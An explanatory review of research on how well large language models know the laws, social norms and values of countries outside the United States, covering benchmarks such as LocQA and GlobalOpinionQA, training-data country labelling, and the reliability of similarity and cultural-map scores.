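# What language models know about norms, laws and values outside the United States, and how it is tested

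## What the tests ask and how they are scored

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and people all over the world consult these chatbots about work, family, money and dealings with the state. The text the models learn from and the people who tune them come disproportionately from English-speaking countries, especially the United States. Researchers therefore test what the models know about other countries' laws, customs and beliefs, and which country's answer a model gives when a question doesn't specify one. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about 90 papers from 2020 to 2024.

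*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) presents LocQA, a set of 44 questions in 12 languages whose answers change from country to country. It introduces the set with the question "When does the tax year end?" In the United Kingdom, the tax year ends on 5 April. In Australia, it ends on 30 June, according to myGov's *Tax time*, a government help page. In India, it starts on 1 April, according to the Income Tax Department's *Definition of "tax year"* (2025), and so ends on 31 March. For an ordinary American taxpayer, it ends on 31 December, though the IRS, the US tax agency, also allows years that end in other months.

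A researcher can ask about a tax deadline without naming a country and record which country's date the model gives. Adding "in Australia" tests whether the model knows the Australian date. If a user in Melbourne asks how long she has left to collect receipts, the answer depends on the same date but must also be usable advice. Other tax questions aren't about dates, such as whether it is rude to ask a colleague how much he pays, or whether cheating on tax is ever justified.

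### Laws, norms and values

The question about the date tests policy knowledge, which covers a country's laws, regulations, public programmes and administrative procedures. The question about rudeness is about social norms, the shared and mostly unwritten rules for acceptable behaviour in a given situation. The question about whether cheating can be justified is about values. Social scientists measure values with value surveys, which ask samples of people in many countries about their beliefs and priorities. Tests of language models use the World Values Survey more than any other.

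Anyone can check an answer about the law against the statute, but the correct answer may change when the statute does. India's definition comes from a new act that took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the Income Tax Department's *Income-tax Act, 2025* (2025), so an answer key for Indian tax questions from before that date needs to be rechecked.

No statute settles whether a behaviour is rude, so researchers have to work from a range of opinions. The largest source on everyday behaviour is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated scenarios, such as reading a newspaper or flirting in a particular situation, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, take each society's average rating as the answer a model should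 give. This is workable but loses information, because an average near zero can come from a society where nobody minds much or from one that is evenly divided. For this kind of reason, Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), argues for comparing models with the whole distribution of human answers.

Norms and values also differ, because people do not always endorse what they think their neighbours expect. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to report the two separately, and the resulting profiles were similar but not identical. When the researchers had language models play members of these communities, the models' answers were usually closer to what people thought was expected than to what they personally believed. The correct answer to a question about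 what "people in Japan think" is therefore ambiguous unless the question specifies personal beliefs or perceived expectations.

### Four tasks

Studies that report on a model's "cultural knowledge" or "cultural bias" may have set it any of four tasks.

| Task | Example | What the tester compares the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| Answering an unspecified prompt, a question that names no country | When does the tax year end? | The answers that hold in different countries, to see which one the model supplies |
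| Estimating what people in a named country think | What share of Australians would say that cheating on tax is never justified? | Survey results |
| Answering as a person from that country, or cultural prompting | You are an Australian. Is cheating on tax ever justified? | The answers Australians gave in the survey |
| Helping a user from that country | I live in Perth and my brother wants me to help him hide income. What should I do? | Local law and norms, as they bear on the user's problem |

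The second task also has a factual version, in which the tester names a country and asks what the law is there. Both versions use country prompts, which are questions that name the country they are about.

A model can do well when a prompt names a country and badly when it doesn't. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green", which is correct in Japan, when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model had the fact but did not use it when the question didn't name the country. Prompts that don't name the country can reveal this failure, but a study also needs prompts that do, or researchers can mistake the failure for ignorance.

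Models respond differently when they estimate how people would answer than when they answer as a person. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested three models by telling them to respond as typical members of each of 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey, and measured their answers in two ways. In one, the model wrote a percentage for each answer option. In the other, the model had to choose one option, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option's letter. The top answer differed between the two methods on 37% of questions. The written percentages matched the surveys better overall, mainly because the models put nearly all the probability on one or two options when they had to choose. Neither method was clearly better at picking the most common human answer.

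This is not limited to countries. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already found a "knowledge-to-simulation gap": some models described a group's opinions more accurately than they could imitate its members. *Bias Cascade* (2026) found a similar gap for social effects in every model it covered. Its score is the share of effects a model gets in the right direction minus the share it reverses. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when judging which way an effect would go and 0.453 when reproducing the effect in a simulation. So a good result on estimation is weak evidence that a model can stand in for survey respondents.

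Helping a user requires still more, because the model has to notice that the country matters, recall the right rule or norm, and adjust its advice to fit. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) points to earlier experiments in which models recognised that countries differ in their values but often failed to adjust their advice. Such mistakes also happen outside experiments. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a Canadian trade report from the 2026 tax season about accountants who had to correct AI-generated guidance that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers.

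Helping is also the hardest task to score, because nobody has surveyed people in a country about what advice they would like. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) describes a test that uses a survey of values instead, with ten personal dilemmas and ten countries. Language models rate how individualist the advice is, and the researchers compare that rating with a World Values Survey score for the user's country. The score runs from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Nigeria's is 1.94. The comparison assumes that people who hold collectivist values in general also want collectivist advice.

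A survey average seems an unreliable guide to what one person needs to hear about one dilemma. Yao and colleagues had people fill in a standard values questionnaire and later rank the values that mattered to them in concrete situations. The order of a pair of values in the questionnaire matched the later rankings about 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A language model translated the later rankings into the questionnaire's categories, which may have hidden a stronger link.

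### Where the right answers come from

Besides statutes and other official documents, researchers draw on surveys and on people who know the country. Surveys show the range of answers across many people rather than one person's impression, but they cover only the questions asked and the people who agreed to answer. In the Global Study of Everyday Norms, the average society's sample was 70% students, with a mean age of 28. Eriksson and colleagues checked three value measures from the same samples against nationally representative surveys and found correlations across countries of 0.73 to 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement). This is decent support for using the study to compare countries, but weaker support for any single country's figure, which typically rests on about 54 ratings per scenario.

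For LocQA, 16 bilingual annotators translated the questions and looked up the answers for each country with at least a million native speakers of the language. A second annotator checked every answer. This works well for emergency numbers and drinking ages. For norms, a handful of annotators can only report the perceived expectation, which is what they believe their compatriots think, and can't measure what their compatriots actually think.

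### What the scores measure

When questions have one right answer, researchers usually score accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. For questions about opinions, they more often measure how similar the model's distribution of answers is to that of survey respondents.

A model's answers can resemble a country's even if the model has learned little about that country. Liu and colleagues found that when OLMo 3.1 wrote down percentages without being given a country, Mongolia's answers were the second closest match among the 66 countries and regions, though the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so any model that spreads its percentages evenly will match them closely.

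A third kind of score is correlation across countries. For a single scenario, the researcher checks whether the societies the model rates as stricter are the ones the survey found to be stricter. Scoring well on this is much harder than getting one society roughly right, since a model can correctly rate laughing at a funeral as worse than laughing at a party without any information about how Peru differs from Poland.

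Correlation still doesn't measure how large the differences between countries are. Suppose three countries' true averages are −1, 0 and +1, and a model estimates −0.1, 0 and +0.1. The correlation is perfect, but the estimated differences are a tenth of their true size. Eriksson and colleagues call this compression and measure it separately by dividing the spread of the model's estimates by the spread in the survey data.

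Unspecified prompts have no single right answer, so Wang and Suresh label each response by the country whose institutions it relies on. An answer about income tax that names the IRS and US tax brackets counts as American. One that gives both US and Chinese brackets counts as "multiple", and one that says only that most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates counts as "generic".

Studies differ in how they score the US default, a model's tendency to answer unspecified prompts with American facts, rules or norms, so their figures are hard to compare. When Mor-Lan and colleagues asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, one model replied that it depends on location and listed the codes for Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan. They count this reply towards US bias because it gives the American code unprompted. Wang and Suresh's scheme would class the same reply as "multiple", which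 they group with answers that commit to no country. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark of information-seeking questions, penalises American rules in reply to a question with no American cue, unless the response prominently identifies them as American, so the phone-code reply would probably pass.

An answer can also match the American one by coincidence. A model that gives 21 as the drinking age when asked in Indonesian might be giving the American answer, but 21 is also the Indonesian answer in LocQA. Mor-Lan and colleagues subtract the matches expected from such overlaps alone.

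### Which model answers, and which model marks

A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, and it is the version people use in chatbots. Testing both can show which stage of training a tendency comes from, but the two need comparable prompts. Base models tend to continue a question rather than answer it, so before the real question, Mor-Lan and colleagues gave both versions three solved examples, such as 2+2, whose answers are the same everywhere.

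Reading thousands of free-text answers takes a long time, so many researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and checked 80 of its judgments by hand, finding 92% agreement. A second judge from OpenAI ranked the models by US bias in almost the same order. These results are reassuring about random error, but less so about an assumption that both judges share. Wang and Suresh chose not to use an LLM judge because a model that defaults to American institutions may miss the same default in another model's answer. Instead, one bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 responses in their study, and a second person relabelled 150 as a check. The risk seems small to me for the LocQA questions, where the judge only has to match an answer against a list, but it is much greater for open-ended judgments such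 as "how individualist is this advice?"

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Almost all of this work treats a country or a language as a culture. None of the papers that Adilazuarda and colleagues surveyed explicitly defined "culture", and most used region or language in its place. The typical design compares one region with a "Western" or American baseline. Adilazuarda and colleagues call this comparison sociologically problematic, since the West contains as many different groups and practices as anywhere else, but useful in practice for showing what models leave out.

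The same caution applies to WEIRD, a common label in this literature for societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Most psychology samples come from such societies. Norway and the United States are both WEIRD, so evidence that a model's answers resemble those of WEIRD societies does not show that the answers are specifically American.

National averages hide more variation on some subjects than on others. On one values questionnaire, Yao and colleagues found an average difference of 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture, compared with 0.354 between the four cultures, so age, region or ethnicity can matter nearly as much as country. The models imitated Singapore's Chinese, Malay and Indian communities more accurately than smaller groups such as Eurasians, which a single score for Singapore would not show.

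Language is an even looser stand-in. French is an official language in 29 countries, and immigrants and foreign students often write in their first language about the rules where they now live. Many researchers therefore use locales, which pair a language with a country, such as Spanish in Mexico. For law, the country is usually the right unit, but some laws vary within a country. The drinking age is 19 in some Canadian provinces and 18 in others, and the minimum wage varies between American states.

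## Which countries the training text and the tests cover

Collections of training text usually record each page's language but not its country, so a Spanish-language page about pensions in Mexico gets the same label as one about pensions in Spain. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to add the country to pages in FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages), two public collections of web pages for training language models. Together these hold 30.9 billion documents, too many for people to label, so the researchers wrote a program that infers a country or territory from each page's web address.

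### Reading a country from a web address

The program looks for six signals in a fixed order, without reading the page itself, and stops at the first one that gives a country.

| Order | Signal | Example | Share of all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A country setting in the address | "country=ca" | 0.05% |
| 2 | Site name plus first folder, in a lookup table | The "uk" folder of a global firm's site | 0.7% |
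| 3 | Full site name, in the lookup table | The main site of *Le Monde* | 11.2% |
| 4 | Registered domain, in the lookup table | The BBC's British domain, for all its subsites | 3.1% |
| 5 | A country code elsewhere in the address | "uk" in front of a company's name | 1.1% |
| 6 | A country ending | .de, .jp | 9.5% |
| – | No signal | A .com site with no other clue | 74.4% |

The researchers built the lookup table beforehand from a sample of pages crawled between 2008 and 2026. Each page added weighted votes for a country, with more weight when its clues agreed. A page with a .fr address counted for 3 votes if the language settings in its code and in the server's reply also pointed to France, and for 2 if it had no such settings. An entry has high confidence if the winning country has at least 20 weighted votes, a 90% share and support from three separate crawls. Medium confidence requires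 7 votes, a 75% share and two crawls, and low confidence requires 3 votes and a 70% share. The program treats the last two signals as weaker than any entry in the table. It ignores address endings that companies everywhere use as branding, such as .ai and .io.

Only 25.6% of documents have a country label, mainly because few of the English pages do. The figure was 57% in an earlier version that had only a small sample of the English pages. The full version adds 25.7 billion English pages, of which only about 19% have a label. The missing labels probably affect American pages most, since British sites often use .uk while American sites mostly use .com. British English is the largest labelled group, with 1.33 billion documents, but this doesn't mean the web holds more British text than American.

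The 25.6% also includes wrong labels. Al-Ghussin's *FineWeb + FineWeb-2 with served-from region annotations* (2026), the notes to an earlier release, states that the rate measures whether the program produced a label, not whether the label is correct. Nobody has a list of the pages' true countries, so Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the labels with the server's country and with the locale declared in the page's code. They drew 1,000 addresses for each level of confidence and made each comparison where the information was available.

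| Confidence | Share of all documents | Label matches server's country | Label matches declared locale | All three differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7.7% | 21.9% | 41.4% | 14.4% |
| Medium | 3.6% | 19.8% | 16.1% | 19.0% |
| Low | 3.7% | 17.1% | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| Not in the lookup table | 10.6% | 37.8% | 17.1% | 33.2% |

The poor match with server locations doesn't show that the lookup table is wrong, because a Kenyan newspaper can rent a server in Ireland. The declared locale is a fairer comparison, though some site owners presumably leave a default in place. A 41% match at the highest level of confidence is still weak. The table also draws on language settings in the pages' code, which should raise the agreement, so the check isn't fully independent.

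Labels of this quality are good enough to show that one country has a hundred times as much text as another, but not to rank countries with similar totals or to establish who wrote a page. Small totals need particular care. In 34% of the sampled locales, more than half of the pages came from a single site. In 83 of these locales, all the pages came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine translations.

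### Where text and cultural tests diverge

Even with these caveats, some regional differences are large. Oceania, which includes Australia and New Zealand, has 719 million English pages in the collection. Middle Africa has several times as many people but only 20.5 million English pages, plus 1.6 million in its main languages other than English. Central Asia has only 4.7 million English pages, but another 15.7 million in its own main languages.

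To find out what the pages are about, Al Ghussin and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 pages from each of 5,954 locales. They used software to group the pages into topics and match each topic to one of 14 categories of culture. Knowledge, concepts and artefacts appear more often in the text than social categories such as the context and purpose of a conversation. This finding is shaky because the program's categories often differed from those people chose. Two people sorted 100 of the topics by hand and settled on a category for 85. The program's final choice matched theirs on only 22% of those 85, compared with about 7% expected from random guessing.

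Comparisons between whole locales are more reliable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mix of categories in Indian English differed from that in American English by 0.071. When a single locale's pages were randomly split in half, the two halves differed by less than 0.002 in 95% of cases. Measuring only how much text is in English would therefore miss real differences between countries that share the language.

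To see whether tests have the same coverage, the researchers surveyed 277 cultural benchmarks (standard sets of test items). Two of the researchers recorded each benchmark's languages, regions and categories from its paper and sample items. The survey lists 36 benchmarks under norms and morals and 32 under knowledge, but only seven under relationships.

Grouping countries into 19 regions gives 266 combinations of region and category. All of them have text, but 56 have no benchmark. The Caribbean lacks one in 11 of the 14 categories, Central America in 10, Central Asia in seven and Middle Africa in six. Values have no benchmark in 18 of the 19 regions, and conversational context and communicative goals have none in 10 regions each.

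A country counts as having text if it has only 50 documents out of 30.9 billion. The result also depends on how much text the researchers include. When an earlier version of the analysis used about a fiftieth of the English pages, the whole Caribbean appeared to lack both text and tests. The finding about missing benchmarks is more reliable because two annotators recorded the benchmarks' coverage by hand, although they often chose different categories.

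Some locales have plenty of text but lack benchmarks, and for others the reverse is true. Bosnian in Bosnia and Herzegovina has 3 million documents but no benchmark for its region, so a model could do badly there without any of these tests revealing it. British English has the most text of all locales, yet no benchmark in eight of the 14 categories. Dzongkha in Bhutan has benchmarks in six categories where the collection has hardly any text, so a model trained on the collection might fail them simply because it had little to learn from.

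Coverage is also uneven beyond cultural tests. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 13,462 dataset records from computational linguistics papers, for tasks ranging from translation to question answering. Only 18.2% of the records have explicit evidence of which country the data represent. Among the country associations in those records, the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany account for 36.4%, while 39 of 197 countries have none. English appears in 71% of the records without a country and 50% of those with one, so this count, too, may miss a lot of American data. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, foreign institutions produced most of the datasets.

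### The countries in general knowledge tests

Developers also compare models on tests of general knowledge, where the mix of countries gets less attention. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions with one correct answer each. Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) audited all of them in *Whose Facts Count?* and found 362, or 8.4%, about the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a municipality was founded. Without Colombia, the Global South's share falls to 5.4%.

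Zahra and colleagues trace the founding-date questions to one contributor, which is plausible but remains an inference. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, had already counted 119 such questions and suspected a single author, but noted that OpenAI's release doesn't identify the contributors. They cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates and correcting errors, among other steps. They balanced the new set by topic and answer type, not by country, so it removes the Colombian cluster but may not correct the wider skew.

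The audit's evidence does not fully support its broader claim that every SimpleQA question requires verification in English. Zahra and colleagues scored each question from 0 to 2 for its dependence on English sources, and every question got a 1, meaning that the sources are primarily English but alternatives exist. They count 99% of the 15,401 source links as English, but their only category for other languages is non-English Wikipedia, so a Colombian government page in Spanish would apparently count as English. Someone who reads Spanish can check the founding date of Sonsón, one of the towns in the set, without any English source. The audit does establish that the questions are all in English and rely heavily on English Wikipedia, which supplies about 40% of the links.

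The skew is much larger in *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a set of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items from Wikipedia tables, such as the films that won a certain South African award between 2017 and 2022. North America accounts for 78% of the questions, and the paper's breakdown by country attributes all 7,049 of these to the United States. Fifteen other countries have about 120 questions each. The remaining 200 questions cover some 45 countries, with three for Nigeria and two for Bangladesh.

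### How an average hides poor results

Every model family tested in ListQA did better on the Americas and Europe than on Africa and Asia. The overall score barely reflects this gap because it is an average weighted by each region's share of the questions.

A hypothetical model that scores 60% on the North American questions and 20% on the rest would score 0.78 × 60 + 0.22 × 20 = 51.2% overall. A second model that scores 50% on both would score 50% overall. The first model would rank higher, although its score outside North America is less than half the second model's.

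ListQA has 285 questions about Africa, 3.2% of its total, and 240 of them are about Egypt or South Africa. A model that went from zero to a perfect score on the African questions would gain 3.2 points overall, less than the 3.9 points it would gain from a five-point improvement on the American questions.

Giving each country equal weight would remove this effect, but only if each country had enough questions. If a model's true accuracy on a country is 30% and the test has 120 questions about it, each scored right or wrong, chance can move the measured score by about eight points in either direction. With three questions, as for Nigeria, the score is close to meaningless. It would be better to report regions separately, with the number of questions beside each score.

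Even separate scores for each region don't measure knowledge of that region alone. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran point out that all their questions are in English, while much of what people write about non-English-speaking countries is in local languages. A model might therefore know a fact in Indonesian and fail to retrieve it in English. Questions about some regions may also be harder than questions about others, since the annotators didn't write matched sets.

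### Why text is not the same as knowledge

A shortage of text may not explain the weak results on Africa and Asia, although Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran suggest it does. They didn't measure the training text, and their own results show that a model can fail to recall widely available facts. Every ListQA answer comes from Wikipedia, which developers commonly include in training, so most of the answers Claude Opus 4.6 missed were probably in its training text. It scored 34.6 out of 100 from memory and 84.7 with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt.

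Page counts are also a poor guide to how well the text covers a particular subject. A page at an Australian web address may be about football, while a .com page may explain Australian tax in detail. A model may learn an emergency number from one clear page, but it may get a tax rule wrong after training on a thousand pages if most predate a change in the law. FineWeb is also only one public collection, and its counts don't show what text a commercial model was trained on. Instruction tuning can then change which learned facts a model gives in its answers.

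A stronger test of the link would be to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of text about one country and compare their answers about it. Without such an experiment, a shortage of text about a country is only a reason to test whether a model knows less about it.

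## Value surveys put to models, and how far the scores can be trusted

One way to find out whose values a model's answers resemble is to give it a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, did this on a large scale in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions with people's answers from each country, and named the set GlobalOpinionQA. Of these questions, 2,203 came from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey.

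Most of the questions are about politics or particular countries and regions, so the set measures opinions on public affairs more than basic values. Some questions are poorly suited to a model. For example, a model has no country, but one question asks whether the economic problems of countries like Greece and Italy threaten "your country".

### GlobalOpinionQA and its three conditions

Durmus and colleagues tested a single Anthropic chatbot, trained mostly on English text and on feedback mainly from North Americans. In the first condition, they gave the model each question as the survey had worded it and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. In the second, they asked how someone from one of six countries would respond. In the third, they put the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country. The model translated the questions itself, and native speakers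 who checked 100 of them rated the translations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5.

With the original wording, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Naming a country moved the answers towards those of people there, but translating the questions didn't have this effect. When the questions were in Russian, the answers still resembled American and Canadian opinion more than Russian opinion.

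Naming a country could also make the model overshoot. One survey question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of both Russians and Americans called it unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% with no country named and 73.9% with Russia named. The explanation it generated was that Russians hold conservative views on sexuality. With Russia named, it also gave "morally acceptable" a probability of only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians had chosen that answer.

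### How the similarity score works

To compare the model with a country, Durmus and colleagues used one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over all questions. The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far apart two sets of percentages are. If P is the model's distribution over the options and Q is the country's, the calculation first takes their average, M = (P + Q)/2. The distance is then

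√( ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M) ),

where each sum runs over the answer options. With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common.

Suppose a question has two options, and a country splits 70/30 while the model splits 30/70. The average is 50/50. The first sum is 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) = 0.119, and the second is the same by symmetry. The square root of 0.119 is about 0.34, so the similarity is about 0.66. With natural logarithms it would be 0.71, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same base.

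A score of 0.66 may sound respectable for a model that has the majority the wrong way round. Other splits give stranger results.

| Model's split | Similarity to a country that splits 70/30 |
|---|---|
| 70/30 | 1.00 |
| 50/50 | 0.83 |
| 30/70 | 0.66 |
| 100/0 | 0.59 |

A model that is certain of the country's majority answer gets the lowest score in the table, below a model that reverses the majority. A model that splits its probability evenly gets 0.83 for this country and would get the same score for one that splits 30/70. The score therefore depends heavily on how confident a model is, apart from which answer it favors.

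Instruction-tuned models are often very confident, so a model can rank as closest to the United States and still be far from American opinion. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the Anthropic model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the survey, 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose it. The model is closer to the Americans than to the Russians, but it doesn't resemble any of the three.

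### The cultural map

The best-known result in this area comes from a much shorter questionnaire. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2024) used it to place five of OpenAI's GPT models on a map of 107 countries and territories.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel designed the map. It uses ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, covering happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, goals for the country and qualities to encourage in children. Principal component analysis finds the two weighted combinations of answers that capture the most variation between people, and these become the map's axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which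 stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. The two axes capture 39% of the variation in the answers, so two people or countries at the same point can still differ substantially.

Tao and colleagues told each model that it was "an average human being responding to the following survey question". They repeated this in ten wordings, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", for every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could try more than one. They then averaged each model's positions and measured the straight-line distance from that average to each country's position.

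GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-4-turbo was closest to the Netherlands, GPT-4 to Australia and GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden. All five models leaned towards self-expression. They varied more on the other axis, with no trend from older to newer models.

These results are better evidence of Western bias than of American bias. The paper lists the three nearest countries for four of the models, and the United States is on none of the lists, which consist mostly of countries in northern or western Europe.

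The instruction also makes the result harder to interpret. The surveys show roughly how an average human being would answer, and that differs from how a Finn would. GPT-4o may have misjudged the average person, or it may have ignored the role and given the default answers from its training. The map doesn't show which of these happened.

### What cultural prompting changed

Tao and colleagues then changed the instruction to "an average human being born in [country] and living in [country]". This reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the survey from 2.42 to 1.57, and brought the answers closer for 71% of countries and territories. GPT-4-turbo's answers moved closer for 81%. But for some countries, answers that had been close to the survey moved far from it.

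| Country or territory | GPT-4o's distance, no country named | GPT-4o's distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Finland's result could come partly from the scoring rather than from ignorance of the country. A country's position is an average over thousands of people, while the researchers set the models to give their single most likely answer. If 60% of a country's people say that most people can be trusted, the country's average lies between the two options, but a model playing an average citizen has to pick one. Over ten questions, a model that always picked the majority answer could end up far from the country's average position. The model may also have exaggerated what is typical of Finland, as the Anthropic model did with Russia, but the distance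 alone doesn't show in which direction it missed.

An average distance also needs something to compare it with. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) supply a comparison in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*. They used a different questionnaire, the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's 24-question Values Survey Module, which scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism. They had ten models, five American and five Chinese, answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers bunched near the middle whatever the country, so India had the smallest raw distance simply because its scores lie close to the global average.

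To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues divide a country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from the country. A model that always gave the global average would score 1, so a score below 1 means the models' imitation was less accurate than the global average. The United States scored 1.99 and Germany 1.13, but 15 of the 20 countries scored below 1, with Bangladesh lowest at 0.59. The Chinese models, too, imitated Americans better than they imitated Chinese people.

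*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), citing Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, notes, however, that Hofstede's formula for each dimension contains a constant that the researcher chooses. Raising a constant by 20 raises the model's score for every country by 20 points, so the data alone don't determine how far a model's scores are from the published country scores. Other constants might change some of the scores below 1, but they would not change the bunching, because a constant shifts a model's scores for all countries equally.

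Tao and colleagues' test covers models up to May 2024. Researchers have since tried country prompts on newer models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, tests them on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Whether the answers survive a change of format

All of these studies assume that a model's answers to a questionnaire reflect something lasting about the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, split this assumption into three and tested each on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Stability means a model's apparent culture doesn't depend on trivial features of the test. Extrapolability means agreement with a country on some issues predicts agreement on others. Steerability means a prompt can make a model answer reliably as a person from a given country.

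One test of stability used 180 four-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the presentation, either by listing the options in reverse order or by asking for the text of the chosen option instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114, with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1).

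Durmus and colleagues had also shuffled the answer options and found that their main conclusions barely changed. The two results are compatible because the studies tested different models, and Durmus and colleagues were checking which countries came out closest over thousands of questions. Individual answers can change a lot without altering that ranking, as long as the changes don't all favour the same countries. The instability is therefore a bigger problem for claims about a single question, or a small gap between two countries, than for claims about a broad regional pattern.

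Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that a questionnaire might miss. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which they preferred. For three of Hofstede's six dimensions, ratings changed significantly when the models had to give reasons. Ratings also changed with the number of points on the scale and with the role in the prompt.

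Some of these changes are substantive. One role's prompt describes a hiring manager at "an organization focused on improvement and progress", while the prompts for a career coach and a job applicant include nothing similar. A sensible reader might well favour a letter with a long-term outlook for such an employer, and long-term orientation was the dimension on which the role mattered most. Reversing the answer options gives better evidence of instability because it doesn't change the question's meaning.

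To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six Hofstede dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the match was close to chance for both the human data and the models' answers. A model or a country that matches Finland on ten questions may therefore not match it on anything else.

Khan and colleagues tested steerability by prompting models to answer as a typical person from each of 15 countries. The average distance between a model and a human population was 6.14 times the distance between two human populations. An automatically optimised prompt with worked examples cut this ratio to 1.94. They conclude that people from another country are a better stand-in for a population than a model prompted to imitate it.

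The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human figures are national averages, which lie close together because individual differences cancel out. An individual Nigerian's answers would probably also be further from the Nigerian average than the Brazilian average is. Still, the drop from 6.14 to 1.94 shows how much judgments of steerability depend on the prompt.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues tested this in their last experiment by asking GPT-4o which of two people from different countries it would rather save. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that offered it. The finding of unequal values thus depended on forcing a choice. It may still be meaningful,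 since a system that has to rank people may have no neutral option either, but it's weak evidence that the model would favour anyone when it didn't have to choose.

### Noise on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, raised similar doubts about the cultural map. They asked twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers its ten questions, using the ten wordings from Tao and colleagues in three tones. The standard tone was neutral, the friendly one included phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative one told the model to answer "directly and decisively".

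For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ spread between models

All three quantities are standard deviations. The first comes from ten runs of the same prompt, the second from the 30 combinations of tone and wording, and the third from the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

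Phi3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rated how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. Its answers varied by 1.40 between runs and by 1.51 between wordings, and the spread between models was 2.16. The ratio of its own variation to the spread between models is (1.40 + 1.51)/2.16 = 1.35, so this pair of model and question fails.

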